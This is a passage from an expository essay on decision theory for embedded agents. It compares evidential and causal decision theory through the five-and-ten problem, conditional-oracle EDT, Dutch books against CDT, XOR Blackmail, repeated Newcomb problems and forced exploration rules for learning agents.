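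6. If we condition on a departure, μ drops out, because it gave departures no probability. That leaves λ with weight ε and κ with weight ε². As ε shrinks, λ takes over completely, and the agent expects a reward of 0 forever.

Suppose that λ and κ each make the agent choose either option half the time, and that κ pays 0.5 a round on average. The expected reward per round after choosing the unknown option is then

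(0.5ε² · 0.5) / (0.5ε + 0.5ε²) = 0.5ε/(1 + ε).

With ε = 0.01, this is about 0.005, while the safe option is still worth nearly 0.5. The agent therefore keeps choosing the safe option and never learns that the other yields 0.8.

Meulemans and colleagues modelled the proof of Proposition 4.29 on the dogmatic prior for AIXI. The AIXI agent in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* can still abandon a policy with an expected reward close to zero. In Proposition 4.29, the value of departing from the policy is exactly zero in the limit, so even a policy that yields no reward counts as a best response.

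AIXI's dogmatic belief is only about the environment, whereas an embedded agent can treat its own departure as evidence that the world was bad all along, even if the departure causes no harm.

Suppose an agent gives probability 0.001 to a poor world, where both options pay nothing, and 0.999 to a rich world, where the safe option pays 0.5 and the unknown option pays 0.8. It also believes that it will choose the unknown option in the poor world and the safe option in the rich one. An EDT agent with these beliefs chooses the safe option, because it expects 0.5 conditional on choosing the safe option and 0 conditional on choosing the unknown one. A CDT agent with the same beliefs keeps the probability of the poor world at 0.001 whichever option it considers. It expects 0.999 · 0.8, or about 0.80, from the unknown option and about 0.50 from the safe one, so it tries the unknown option.

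After the EDT agent has chosen the safe option and received 0.5, it knows that it is in the rich world. But it believes that it never chooses the unknown option in the rich world, so that act now has probability zero and its expectation is again undefined.

Meulemans and colleagues defend this link between an agent's acts and its beliefs about the world. They argue that an agent's deliberation is part of the universe, so treating its choice as an intervention from outside throws away useful evidence. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents. An agent that recognises the similarity can infer that its twin will choose as it does, and both do better by cooperating. However, Meulemans and colleagues accept that the link may make dogmatic beliefs worse, and they consider safe exploration an open problem.

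The second half of Proposition 4.29 proves the same result as the first, but for agents that treat their policies as separate from the environment, and the construction uses the same conditional probabilities. The proposition therefore does not by itself show that EDT is worse off than its rivals. Both results depend on the agents being uncertain about rewards as well as about each other.

Repeated games in which players see every move and know the payoffs give a better reason to think that evidential agents have an extra problem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that when the players treat their own policies as separate from those of others, any stable play based on their subjective beliefs matches the play of some Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues show that the corresponding result fails for embedded agents. Some of these agents' subjective equilibria lead to behaviour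 that no equilibrium based on the true similarities between the agents would produce. This happens because agents who know the payoffs can still be wrong about what their own departures from the equilibrium would reveal about the other players.

### Conditional-oracle EDT

Jessica Taylor's conditional-oracle EDT tries to repair the undefined expectations by exploiting the fragility of the bad outcome in the five-and-ten problem. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. A conditional oracle compares conditional probabilities. The agent asks it whether winning is more probable given one act or the other, and performs the one with the higher conditional probability of winning.

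The oracle's answers may be random, so the theory uses probability distributions over possible oracles. If a distribution makes the agent certain to take the $5, accuracy does not constrain the oracle's answers about the $10. The theory removes this freedom as follows, counting the $10 as a win and the $5 as a loss.

1. Consider only distributions that give every possible oracle some probability. Some of these oracles recommend the $5 and some the $10, so both acts have positive probability and both conditionals exist.
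2. For each such distribution, work out the accurate answers to questions about it. Taking the $10 always wins and taking the $5 always loses, so the accurate recommendation is always the $10.
3. Take a sequence of these distributions, and the sequence of accurate answers to them. If both sequences approach the same limit, that limit is acceptable. (The full definition also allows averages of such limits.)
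4. Since the accurate answers recommend the $10 at every step, the limit does too.

The agent therefore takes the $10 with certainty and still has a well-defined expectation for taking the $5. Certainty of taking the $5 is not an acceptable limit, because an agent given accurate answers about any nearby distribution would take the $10. For any finite set of programs that consult the oracle, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one acceptable distribution exists. Game theorists use a similar idea in trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which keeps only equilibria that are limits of play as the chance of a mistake shrinks to zero.

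We can think of the agent as learning from an infinite series of agents that explore less and less, although it never explores. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* describes a finite version for agents built on logical inductors. An agent with a brain of size 10^1000 could simulate one with a brain of size 10^999 facing the same choice, and learn from it how the act relates to the payoff. The larger agent could then choose well even if it faces the problem only once.

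Both ideas work for the five-and-ten problem because the payoffs follow from its description. They would not help the diner. He can imagine versions of himself that visit the corner restaurant more and more rarely, but none of them knows more about its food than he does.

A more serious difficulty arises when a problem involves several choices. Suppose a gatekeeper can end a game with a payoff of 0 or pass control to a chooser, who takes either 1/2 or 1. Both want the highest possible payoff, so the gatekeeper should pass control and the chooser should take 1. But the gatekeeper passing and the chooser taking 1/2 is also an acceptable limit. The following probabilities show why, where the chooser's column gives what it would take if it had control.

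| Gatekeeper | Chooser | Payoff | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 − ε − 2ε² |
| Ends the game | 1 | 0 | ε |
| Passes | 1 | 1 | ε² |
| Ends the game | 1/2 | 0 | ε² |

Every combination has positive probability, so all the conditional probabilities are defined. The expected payoff given that the chooser takes 1 is ε²/(ε + ε²) = ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.01 when ε is 0.01. The expected payoff given that it takes 1/2 is about 1/2, so the chooser takes 1/2. The gatekeeper expects about 1/2 from passing and 0 from ending the game, so it passes. As ε shrinks, these recommendations stay the same and the probability of the first row approaches 1.

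The chooser's expectation for taking 1 is well defined, but it assumes that the gatekeeper forfeits the game almost exactly when the chooser would have made the better choice. This works like a threat that nobody has a reason to carry out. The gatekeeper never carries it out, but it still makes the two of them lose half of the available payoff.

The definition allows this because it requires only that absurd behaviour become rare, so most of the rare behaviour can still be absurd. In the table, the absurd combination has probability ε and the sensible one ε², so the absurd one is much more likely given that the chooser takes 1. Proposition 4.29 works the same way, with weight ε on the world that punishes departures and ε² on the random one. If we swap the two probabilities in the table, the chooser's expectation for taking 1 becomes 1/(1 + ε), so the chooser takes 1.

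### Whether acts of probability zero matter

A defender of EDT may argue that if the agent will never take the $10, its opinion of the $10 shouldn't count against EDT, since probability theorists routinely ignore events of probability zero.

But the agent needs this opinion to decide against the $10. Suppose two agents are both certain that they will take the $5, and agree about everything else that has positive probability. One expects taking the $10 to yield 0, and the other expects it to yield 10. The first takes the $5 and the second takes the $10. An observer who already knows which note an agent will take can ignore the other note, but the agent can't, because it chooses by evaluating both.

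The defender may then point out that real systems are never perfectly deterministic. We could add a little random noise to the agent's acts, calculate the conditional expectations, and let the noise shrink to zero. This would be a good solution if every kind of noise gave the same limit.

In a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents, an evidential agent's choice can depend on whether noise affects both agents together or each independently. With the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein use, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose both agents are almost certain to cooperate. If noise always affects them together, an agent that defects can infer that its twin has too. It expects 1 from defecting and 2 from cooperating, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues use a limit of this kind to show that mutual cooperation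 can be an equilibrium. But if noise affects each agent independently, an agent that defects still expects its twin to cooperate. It expects nearly 3 from defecting, so it defects.

EDT's advice differs between the two cases, even though the noise disappears in both. The choice of noise determines what a departure would be evidence of. EDT was supposed to get that from the agent's beliefs, but those beliefs don't settle it when the agent gives the departure probability zero.

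### Natural uncertainty about one's own choice

A more promising reply is that an agent should never be certain of its choice while deliberating, because it might still find a good argument for any of its options. On this view the agent already has all the uncertainty it needs, and artificial noise is a hack. Meulemans and colleagues take a similar approach. Their agents are uncertain which policy they are running, and this uncertainty replaces counterfactuals about what would happen if a fixed program gave a different output. Nobody has yet defined such counterfactuals satisfactorily.

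This reply deals with the five-and-ten problem in its simplest form, where any positive probability gives the right answer. It is less convincing for an agent with a long record, whose remaining uncertainty can be too small to protect it from small errors. Suppose an agent estimates the chance that it will take the $10 from its own past behaviour, using Laplace's rule of succession, which gives probability 1/(n + 2) to something that has not happened in n trials. After 998 rounds of taking the $5, the agent gives the $10 a probability of 0.001, and an error of 0.0005 in the joint estimate is then enough for a tie.

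Even a perfectly accurate estimate may mislead the agent, depending on where the agent's uncertainty comes from. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior act, and that will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it takes the best act, then it has been damaged and would pay a significant sum to be reset. If the choice is between $5 and $10, and a reset costs $8, the agent expects to end up with $2 by taking the $10 and $5 by taking the $5. It therefore takes the $5, and its belief that only a damaged agent would take the $10 remains true. A CDT agent would not make this mistake, because it does not regard taking the $10 as a cause of cosmic rays.

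Natural uncertainty is meant to come from a better source. If the agent takes the $10 because it has found a good argument for doing so, then taking it is good news. In practice, an agent's uncertainty will probably be a mixture. Let d be the probability that it takes the $10 because of a good argument, and m the probability that it takes it because of a malfunction. Its conditional expectation for the $10 is then

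(10d + 2m)/(d + m),

which is greater than 5 only if d is greater than 0.6m. The total amount of uncertainty makes no difference here, since doubling both d and m leaves the result unchanged.

An agent that has just begun to deliberate may well meet this condition, because it still has many arguments to consider. As it settles on the $5, d falls, while the chance of a malfunction stays about the same. I think the main weakness of the reply is that it works best for an agent that has not yet made up its mind, while the learnability objection is about agents that have repeated the same choice for so long that they have little left to deliberate about.

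## Causal agents and counterfactual beliefs that experience cannot correct

A CDT agent that is certain it will take the $5 can still put a value on the $10. *An argument against some causal decision theories*, a post on a philosophy blog, gives the formula that the philosophers Gibbard and Harper proposed for the counterfactual expectation of an act a:

Σₛ P(if I did a, s would be the case) · u(a and s).

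Since the formula does not divide by P(a), the agent needs only a belief about each sentence of the form "if I did a, s would be the case", which it can have even if it never does a. But that belief may be wrong. A CDT agent that believes it would get nothing if it took the $10 assigns that action a well-defined expected value of 0, so it takes the $5. Because it never takes the $10, experience cannot correct its belief.

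### What performing an act can test

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes a minimal constraint. Write C(A | B) for "if B were the case, A would be". Then

C(A | B) and B together imply A.

In words, if the agent believes that an act would have a certain result, and performs the act without getting that result, the belief was false. The agent can therefore test a belief about any act by performing it. If the diner thinks dinner at the corner restaurant would be bad, one good dinner there shows that he was wrong.

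The constraint does not cover acts the agent does not perform, and it is weaker than it looks for acts the agent does perform. A game in Demski's *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018) illustrates the second point. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and the agent wins 1 if the sides match and 0 if they differ. In Demski's version, the opponent sees the agent's coin before choosing and always shows the other side, so the agent gets 0 in every round.

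Now suppose the agent's counterfactual beliefs hold the opponent's coin fixed. After playing heads and losing to tails, it believes that tails would have won. If, before a round, it thinks it will play heads with probability q, it expects the opponent to show tails with probability q. Its counterfactual expectation is therefore 1 − q for heads and q for tails, so it prefers the side it thinks it is less likely to play. If it leans towards heads it switches to tails, and vice versa, until q settles at 1/2 and it expects 1/2 from either side.

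The agent keeps this expectation however many times it loses. After 1,000 rounds, it has played heads about 500 times and got 0 each time. In the other rounds it played tails, and it believes that heads would have yielded 1. Its average for heads over all 1,000 rounds is therefore about 1/2, as it predicted, but half of the results in that average are ones it never observed. The agent still satisfies the minimal constraint, because in each round it ends up with the correct value for the act it performed.

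Suppose the agent may also decline to play and receive a sure 1/4. An EDT agent that understands the game expects 0 from heads and 0 from tails, so it takes the 1/4. The CDT agent expects 1/2 from playing, refuses the 1/4, and is 250 worse off after 1,000 rounds. (Demski's text has the EDT agent chasing the 1/2, which must be a slip, since he has just said that it expects 0.)

A defender of CDT has a good answer to this particular case. The opponent moves second, so the agent's coin causes the opponent's coin. An agent with the right causal graph would therefore expect 0 from both sides. Demski's agent goes wrong because his example comes from a framework that lets the designer give the agent any counterfactual beliefs, including bad ones.

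The answer fails when the opponent predicts the coin. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a choice of this kind in which CDT loses money in expectation. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. She has already put $3 in each box she predicted the buyer would not take. If she is right 75% of the time, the box the buyer takes contains 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average. At least one box always contains $3, so a CDT buyer's counterfactual expectations for the two boxes add up to at least $3, and he values at least one of them at $1.50 or more. He pays $1 for it and loses 25 cents on average. The causal graph is correct here, since the contents were fixed before the choice.

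Some causal theorists reply that the problem lies in the agent's attitude to risk. Jack Spencer and Ian Wells argued that CDT recommends a gamble in unstable decisions where it is rational to play it safe. Solomon (2025) responds in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated* that CDT recommends the gamble only to a risk-neutral agent. A causal theorist can adopt risk aversion, or argue that risk aversion is irrational and reject the intuition in favour of playing it safe.

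Risk aversion changes how an agent acts on its forecast but doesn't make the forecast more accurate. In the pennies game, an agent that treats an even chance of winning as a one-in-five chance would value playing at 0.2 and take the sure 0.25. But it would still believe that it wins half the time. If the sure payment fell to 0.1, it would go back to playing and lose every round.

### Counterfactuals that nobody can systematically correct

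Demski's own response is that the agent should correct its predictable errors: "you should not be able to systematically correct your counterfactuals". No efficient method should keep improving on the agent's predictions for the acts it takes, just as none should keep improving on a logical inductor's prices. In the pennies game, the simple correction of replacing 1/2 with 0 would improve the forecast in every round, so the agent's counterfactuals violate the principle even though they satisfy the minimal constraint.

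Sam Eisenstat, whose theorem about logical inductors supplied the setting for the example, tends to call such environments unfair. The payoff of each act depends on which act the agent actually takes, so no agent can do well. Demski thinks that this misdescribes the game. If the opponent can see the coin, the agent gets 0 however it plays, and its belief that the other side would have won is a bad account of the situation. The option of declining for 1/4 supports Demski, because it lets an agent with better counterfactuals do better, and it is hard to call an environment unfair when more accurate forecasts lead to higher payoffs.

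Fusco makes a related argument in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, that an agent's credences in counterfactuals about its own acts collapse into conditional probabilities once we account for the agent updating on having acted. The minimal constraint suggests why. If the agent has done a, then "if I did a, s would be the case" is true exactly when s is true. Once the agent knows that it did a, its probability for the counterfactual must therefore equal its probability for s, which is now P(s | a).

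Suppose a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem initially gives the opaque box a 50% chance of being full. If it takes only that box, then before opening it the agent raises its probability for "if I took one box, I would get $1,000,000" to 99%, the accuracy of the predictor. A causal theorist may answer that only the earlier probability should guide the choice, because the agent held it while still free to choose. This answer implies that the agent expects to change its mind, in a predictable direction, as soon as it acts.

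### A Dutch book

A bookmaker can profit from that change of mind. Demski first showed how in *Dutch-Booking CDT*, using a problem that Gibbard and Harper published in 1978. A man in Damascus can stay or run to another city. Death has predicted which city he will choose and is waiting for him there. *Cheating Death in Damascus* explains that solutions to such problems tend to be unstable, because an agent's expectations of an act change as it grows confident that it will choose that act. The more certain the man is that he will stay, the better running looks. A CDT agent ends up choosing each act with probability 1/2 and giving itself a 50% chance of survival, although Death's prediction is perfect and the agent is sure to die.

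The bookmaker makes two offers.

1. Along with the choice of city, the agent may pay 1 unit of utility for a bet that pays 3 if it survives. The agent evaluates this offer as part of its act, so it uses its counterfactual probability of survival. The bet is worth 0.5 · 3 − 1 = 0.5, and the agent accepts.
2. Immediately after the act, before the agent learns anything else, the bookmaker offers it 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. The agent has now acted, so it uses the probability of survival given its act, which is 0. The promise looks free, and the agent accepts again.

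| | Agent dies | Agent survives |
|---|---|---|
| Bet made with the act | −1 | +2 |
| Promise made after the act | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The agent loses 0.5 whatever happens. It can foresee this loss and still accept the bet, because the bookmaker will make the second offer whether or not it took the first. When it chooses, the bet improves its prospects by 0.5 either way. It would like to stop its later self from making the promise, but it has no way to do so in this set-up. Oesterheld and Conitzer likewise extend their two-box case into a Dutch book over time.

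In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski extends this claim to any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. Suppose an agent will perform an act a with probability p, and its counterfactual expectation c for a is higher than its conditional expectation e. Before the agent decides, the bookmaker sells it a certificate that pays c minus the utility the agent actually gets if it does a, and is void otherwise. At that point, the agent values the certificate at p(c − e). While deciding, it evaluates a by its counterfactual expectation, so it values the certificate at c − c = 0 if it does a. The certificate is also worth 0 if it does anything else, so the agent will sell it back for any small sum.

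In the pennies game, c is 1/2, e is 0 and p is 1/2 for heads. The certificate is worth 0.25 to the agent beforehand. The bookmaker can charge 0.2 for it and buy it back for 0.1, so the agent loses 0.1 before anyone shows a coin.

A commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT* objects that a bet on a decision can change that decision. In his example, going left is worth 0 and going right is worth −10. The agent will go right only if a cosmic ray hits it, which would lower its payoff by another 1,000. Its counterfactual expectation for going right is −10, but its conditional expectation is about −1,010. To exploit the difference, the bookmaker might sell the agent a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if it goes right and no ray has hit it. Going right with this bet is worth −10 − 1 + 12 = 1, which makes it the best act, so the agent would choose it. Going right would then no longer be evidence of a cosmic ray,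 and the two expectations would agree.

Demski answers with much smaller bets. Suppose the chance of a ray is one in a million. Before the decision, the agent pays a millionth of a unit for a bet worth about two millionths, which pays 2 if the agent goes right and a ray has hit it. During the decision, the bookmaker offers the agent a tenth of a millionth for a promise to pay 2 in the same event. The agent is about to go left and expects the promise to cost it nothing, so it accepts. It ends up nine tenths of a millionth poorer, and the bets are too small to change which way it goes.

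Even this version assumes that an agent hit by the ray still makes the promise its undamaged self would have made. If the ray also made the agent refuse the promise, the agent would be nearly 2 units richer, and the loss would no longer be certain. The same difficulty arises whenever an agent performs an act only by accident, because what it decides in the ordinary case may not determine what it does in the accidental one. So the argument is most secure for acts the agent seriously considers, as in Death in Damascus.

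Another commenter suggests that the causal agent could avoid the bookmaker by never deciding. An agent that notices it is about to stay could treat this as evidence and reconsider, then notice that it is about to run and reconsider again. This is not much of an improvement, because a theory of choice is supposed to produce a choice.

Demski also asks how much a sure loss should count against a theory. Agents that follow EDT or CDT sometimes make plans that they later want to abandon, though he thinks only CDT agents are open to a Dutch book of this kind. He does not take the argument to favour EDT outright, because an agent might keep the two expectations equal, as the argument requires, while computing its counterfactuals separately. He wants to leave room for this because EDT's way of reasoning about an act goes wrong in a puzzle called Troll Bridge.

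### Acts that are never taken

The bookmaker's profit is always less than p(c − e). If the gap between the two expectations is 1, the agent can lose up to 0.5 on an act of probability 0.5, and up to 0.001 on an act of probability 0.001. If p is 0, the certificate is worthless to the agent, so the bookmaker can't sell it. Demski concedes that his principle about correction has the same limit, which he calls a "major caveat". He accepts that a CDT agent and an EDT agent could satisfy all his conditions and still behave differently forever.

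So the argument constrains the diner's opinion of restaurants he visits, and perhaps of those he might visit, but it does not constrain the opinion that created the problem, which is about the restaurant he is certain to avoid.

One could try to close the gap by treating a CDT agent as the limit of a series of agents that give every act some probability, as trembling-hand equilibrium does in game theory. The argument would apply to each agent in the series, and so perhaps to the limit. Demski says this approach would have some force if someone gave a reason to require it, but he doesn't offer one.

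His example of permanent disagreement is XOR Blackmail, a story that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use in arguing for a rival to both theories. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect and honest predictor knows whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these statements is true: "there is damage" and "you will pay if you get this letter". ("XOR" is the logician's name for "exactly one of the two". Yudkowsky, in *termite dilemma*, objects to the word "blackmail", since the predictor did not put the termites there and isn't threatening to.)

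An EDT agent who receives the letter reasons that if she pays, there is no damage and she loses $1,000, whereas if she refuses, there is damage and she loses $1,000,000. So she pays. A CDT agent reasons that the termites are either there or not, and that paying will not remove them, so she refuses. Given the rule for sending the letter, the EDT agent receives it only when there is no damage, and the CDT agent receives it only when there is.

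| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, pays, loses $1,000 |
| Agent who would refuse | Letter, refuses, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Demski summarises the case by saying that both agents expect disaster not to occur after their acts and that both are right. According to the table, this is true only of the payer. A refuser who gets the letter does have termites, and she expects them if she understands the rule and knows that she will refuse. But Demski's conclusion that both agents are right still holds. Each loses the amount she forecasts, $1,000 for the payer and $1,000,000 for the refuser, so neither ever finds her forecast mistaken.

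They disagree about the act each of them avoids. The payer believes that refusing would have come with a million dollars of damage. The refuser believes that paying would have left her with the damage and $1,000 less. Neither observes a case that tests her own belief. An occasional refusal would not help the payer, because a perfect predictor would foresee it and send the letter that time only if there were termites. Every refusal she tried would therefore seem to confirm that refusing is disastrous.

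The payer's mistake, if it is one, shows up only when we count the houses that get no letter. If 100 of 1,000 houses have termites and all the owners would pay, 900 get letters and pay $900,000 in total. If all would refuse, 100 get letters and nobody pays. Either way, 100 houses are infested, and the payers get only a different pattern of letters for their money.

For this reason Demski doubts that XOR Blackmail counts against equating the two theories. The predictor has to work out what the owner would do with a letter even when it sends none, so her policy matters, not just her act. Demski would apply an "updateless" theory, under which the owner follows the policy that looked best before any letter arrived. That policy is to refuse, which saves $1,000 whenever the house has no termites. This may well be the right verdict on the puzzle, but it depends on the predictor's stated rule, which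 the owner would have to know already.

Demski's scary door example, from the preceding companion post, involves no predictor. The agent's prior gives some probability to the hypothesis that doors of a certain red colour hide monsters who will destroy the universe if disturbed. The agent can't get any evidence about this from outside the doors. If the doors are safe, the agent has various reasons to open one occasionally. An agent that refuses may never learn to act well in its world, while an agent that follows a rule requiring it to explore will eventually open a door, whether or not it hides monsters.

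Demski deliberately makes his principle about correction too weak to require the agent to open the door. Any principle strong enough to guarantee true beliefs about the doors would have to require someone to go through one. He compares choosing between kinds of counterfactual to choosing between priors. We might hope that learning removes the difference, but in this case we might not want learning to be that powerful.

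### When feedback corrects a causal belief

Economists and computer scientists have recently described the same situation without exotic predictors. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) model an agent that is unsure which causal model is true. In each period it intervenes on some variables, observes the values of others, and updates its probabilities over the models. It considers the value of information when choosing interventions. It also has beliefs in reserve, which it adopts if it observes something its current models rule out.

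A steady state is a pair consisting of a set of beliefs and an act, which meets two conditions:

- the act is optimal given the beliefs, counting what the agent expects to learn from it;
- whatever the agent can observe after the act, under the true model, leaves its current beliefs unchanged.

The same act is then optimal next time, and nothing new comes in.

Two stories show that experience can correct some wrong models but not others. In the first, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects the bounty to make people hunt snakes, which would give him a payoff of −1, including the bounty's cost, compared with −2 for doing nothing. He has not considered that people might breed cobras to collect the money. They do, the snakes escape, and he gets −5. This result contradicts his model, so he adopts the true one and withdraws the bounty.

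In the other story, the members of a tribe get up before dawn every day to perform a ritual because they believe the sun would not rise without it. They expect a payoff of 9 if they perform the ritual and 0 if they omit it. The sun rises every day, they receive the 9 they expected, and they never omit the ritual. These figures are consistent with a sunrise worth 10 and a ritual that reduces the payoff by 1, in which case the tribe loses 1 a day unnecessarily.

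The governor and the tribe are equally certain and equally wrong, and neither sees any value in an experiment. But the governor's model is wrong about the bounty, which he introduces, whereas the tribe's model is right about performing the ritual and wrong only about omitting it. The tribe would also pass Demski's test, since its forecast for the act it performs is exactly right every morning.

Halpern and colleagues prove that if nothing in the environment is random and the true model is among those the agent could come to consider, its beliefs and acts always reach a steady state. This is because there are finitely many models, and each time the agent changes its current belief, it rules out at least one of them. The agent may still settle on a false belief, as the tribe example shows.

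When outcomes are random, the agent may never settle on one act. Suppose it considers two models. In the first, act R succeeds 75% of the time and act L 50%. In the second, R succeeds 50% of the time and L 75%. In truth, both succeed 50% of the time. If the agent keeps choosing R, it sees a success rate of 50%, which supports the second model, so it switches to L. It then sees 50% for L, which supports the first model, so it switches back to R, and the cycle repeats forever.

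This agent does violate Demski's principle. If b is its probability for the model that favours R, it expects 0.5 + 0.25b from R and 0.75 − 0.25b from L. The larger of these is always at least 0.625, so whenever the agent picks the act it thinks more likely to succeed, its forecast is too high by at least 0.125. Anyone who noticed this error could correct it, but the agent can't, because neither of its models allows both acts to succeed only half the time.

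### Whether experience has to decide

The tribe's belief about the sun is false by anyone's standards. It is harder to show that a belief about what would have happened in Newcomb's problem is false, and some writers doubt that there is a fact for experience to reveal. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* attributes to Eisenstat a subjective theory of counterfactuals modeled on probability theory. The axioms of probability require the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to 1, but they don't determine how likely rain is. Similarly, the subjective theory holds that rationality imposes a few coherence conditions on counterfactual beliefs and otherwise leaves them open. Demski calls one version "Permissive CDT". It includes the minimal constraint and perhaps other axioms, so long as they are weak enough to let a rational agent take both boxes.

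He tests it on a repeated Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, $1 in the small box and either $10 or nothing in the big one. The agent weighs two hypotheses. Under the first, the contents are fixed whatever the agent does, so taking both boxes always pays $1 more. Under the second, the contents match the act, so taking only the big box pays $10 and taking both pays $1. If the agent is sure to take both, the result is $1 under either hypothesis, and the agent learns nothing. Suppose instead that the agent is undecided, with a probability of 1/2 for each act.

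| Hypothesis | Expected from one box | Expected from both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Contents are fixed | $5 | $6 |
| Contents match the act | $10 | $1 |

The agent takes one box and finds $10. This seems to support the hypothesis that the contents match the act, which predicted exactly that amount. But the agent also estimates what taking both boxes would have paid. If it mostly believes that the contents were fixed, it concludes that the big box was full and that taking both would have paid $11. No observation will ever contradict this estimate, so it can stay at $11 forever.

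In a logical inductor, a trader who bet that both boxes would pay $1 would probably lose the stake. If the bet had been conditional on taking both boxes, the trader would have got the stake back, as in Garrabrant's example of the 5 and the 10. Demski considers this result likely but says it still needs checking.

Eisenstat once defended the agent's beliefs as perfectly reasonable. An agent that believes the contents are fixed takes one box only as an experiment, since it always expects more from taking both. It could therefore suppose that the predictor fills the big box when the agent takes one box as an experiment, but would leave it empty if the agent took one box for the money. This supposition fits everything the agent has seen and will see. According to Demski, Eisenstat later accepted the Dutch-book argument, and the two now largely agree.

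The defence is coherent, but its drawback is clearer outside Newcomb's problem. Suppose the diner tries the corner restaurant as an experiment and has a superb dinner. He could conclude that the cook makes an effort only for curious strangers, and that if he came back because he expected a good dinner, he would get a bad one. The minimal constraint allows this belief, since he has never come for that reason. He could experiment for years without learning anything he can use. Demski makes a similar complaint about the five-and-ten problem, where we want an agent to learn what the $10 is worth by taking it.

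He would therefore add constraints that make counterfactual expectations approach conditional ones as feedback accumulates, without forcing them to be equal at every moment. He has not worked out what those constraints are. If a predictor really did reward only experiments, an agent whose constraints kept it from taking that hypothesis seriously would do worse than a permissive agent that happened to believe it from the start.

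## Forced exploration and what it teaches

The tribe would learn the truth about the sun if everyone overslept once. Forced exploration makes an agent occasionally depart from its usual choice in this way. For example, a diner who rolls a die every Friday and eats at the corner restaurant whenever it lands on six will find out how good the food is, even without curiosity or patience.

Exploration gives every act some probability, so that EDT has a defined expectation for each, and it supplies observations for estimating those expectations. A commenter on the online post *An environment for studying counterfactuals* calls the first use a hack but accepts the second. An agent that faces a single decision has no later rounds in which to use what it learns, so it explores only to keep each act's expectation defined.

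### Rules for exploring

Under the simplest rule, the agent picks an act at random with a fixed probability ε in each round, and otherwise takes the act it favours. In the earlier choice between a safe option worth 0.5 and an unknown option that is in fact worth 0.8, an agent with an ε of 0.1 picks each option at random in 5% of rounds. If it wrongly thinks the unknown option is worthless, it will still try it in 5% of rounds, and the first trial will correct its belief. After that it takes the unknown option in 95% of rounds. It loses 0.3 in each of the other rounds, or 0.015 a round on average, compared with the nearly 0.3 a round it lost because of its false belief.

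A fixed ε also limits how much small probabilities can magnify errors. If every act has a probability of at least 0.05, an error of 0.0005 in the joint estimate adds at most 0.01 to the error in the conditional expectation. The rich trader in Garrabrant's example could safely bet against the 10 only because the agent never took it. Forced exploration makes the agent sometimes take it, so the trader loses its wealth. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* reports that the agent then comes to take the 10 in all but at most a fraction ε of rounds.

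*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) adds the condition that the agent cannot predict when it will explore. A diner who has seen the die land on three knows that he won't go to the corner restaurant tonight, so his probability of going is zero again. He can also dismiss his earlier visits as experiments that have no bearing on an ordinary evening.

One proposed rule makes exploration unpredictable by having the agent take any act it is too sure it will not take. Suppose "too sure" means giving the act a probability below 5%, and suppose the agent dislikes the act. A well-calibrated agent can't keep the probability below 5%, because it would then take the act every time. It can't keep the probability well above 5% either, because the rule would then not apply and it would never take the act. The probability therefore stays around 5%, and the agent takes the act about one time in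 20, at moments it can't foresee.

An older version of this rule, the chicken rule, comes from work on agents that choose by searching for proofs. Suppose such an agent takes the 5 if it can prove the sentence S, "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0", and otherwise takes the 10. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem implies that the agent takes the 5, provided it searches for long enough. Löb's theorem is that if a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.

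1. Suppose S is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent gets 5. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the 10, and an "if" sentence with a false first half counts as true.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's own logic can establish this.
4. By Löb's theorem, S is provable, and the agent takes the 5.

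Under the chicken rule, an agent takes an act as soon as it proves that it won't. An agent with consistent logic can then never find such a proof, so the argument fails. *Troll Bridge*, a post presenting results by Eisenstat, turns this rule into ordinary exploration in three steps. It replaces "if you can prove you won't do it" with "if its probability is zero", then with "if its probability is below ε", and finally with a random device outside the agent.

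A fixed ε continues to reduce the agent's reward long after the agent has learned everything it can, so a designer would like the rate of exploration to fall to zero. To show how fast it can fall, the table compares three rates at which the agent might be forced to try a disfavoured act.

| Chance of a forced trial in round n | Expected trials in 1,000 rounds | In a million rounds | In total |
|---|---|---|---|
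| 0.05 | 50 | 50,000 | No limit |
| 1/n | 7.5 | 14.4 | No limit |
| 2⁻ⁿ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An exploration rate of 1/n becomes arbitrarily small as n grows, yet the expected number of trials grows without bound. At a rate of 2⁻ⁿ, the agent can expect only one trial in its whole life and has a 29% chance of never making any.

Whether the rich trader eventually runs out of money depends on the total probability of exploration over all rounds. Suppose it starts with ten units of money, bets one unit each round that the 10 is worse, and loses the bet whenever the agent takes the 10. If the agent explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ in round n, the trader expects to lose one unit altogether, so it almost certainly keeps enough money to hold the agent on the 5 forever. If the probability is 1/n, its expected losses reach ten units by round 12,367. A richer trader would last longer, but at 1/n it would still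 eventually run out.

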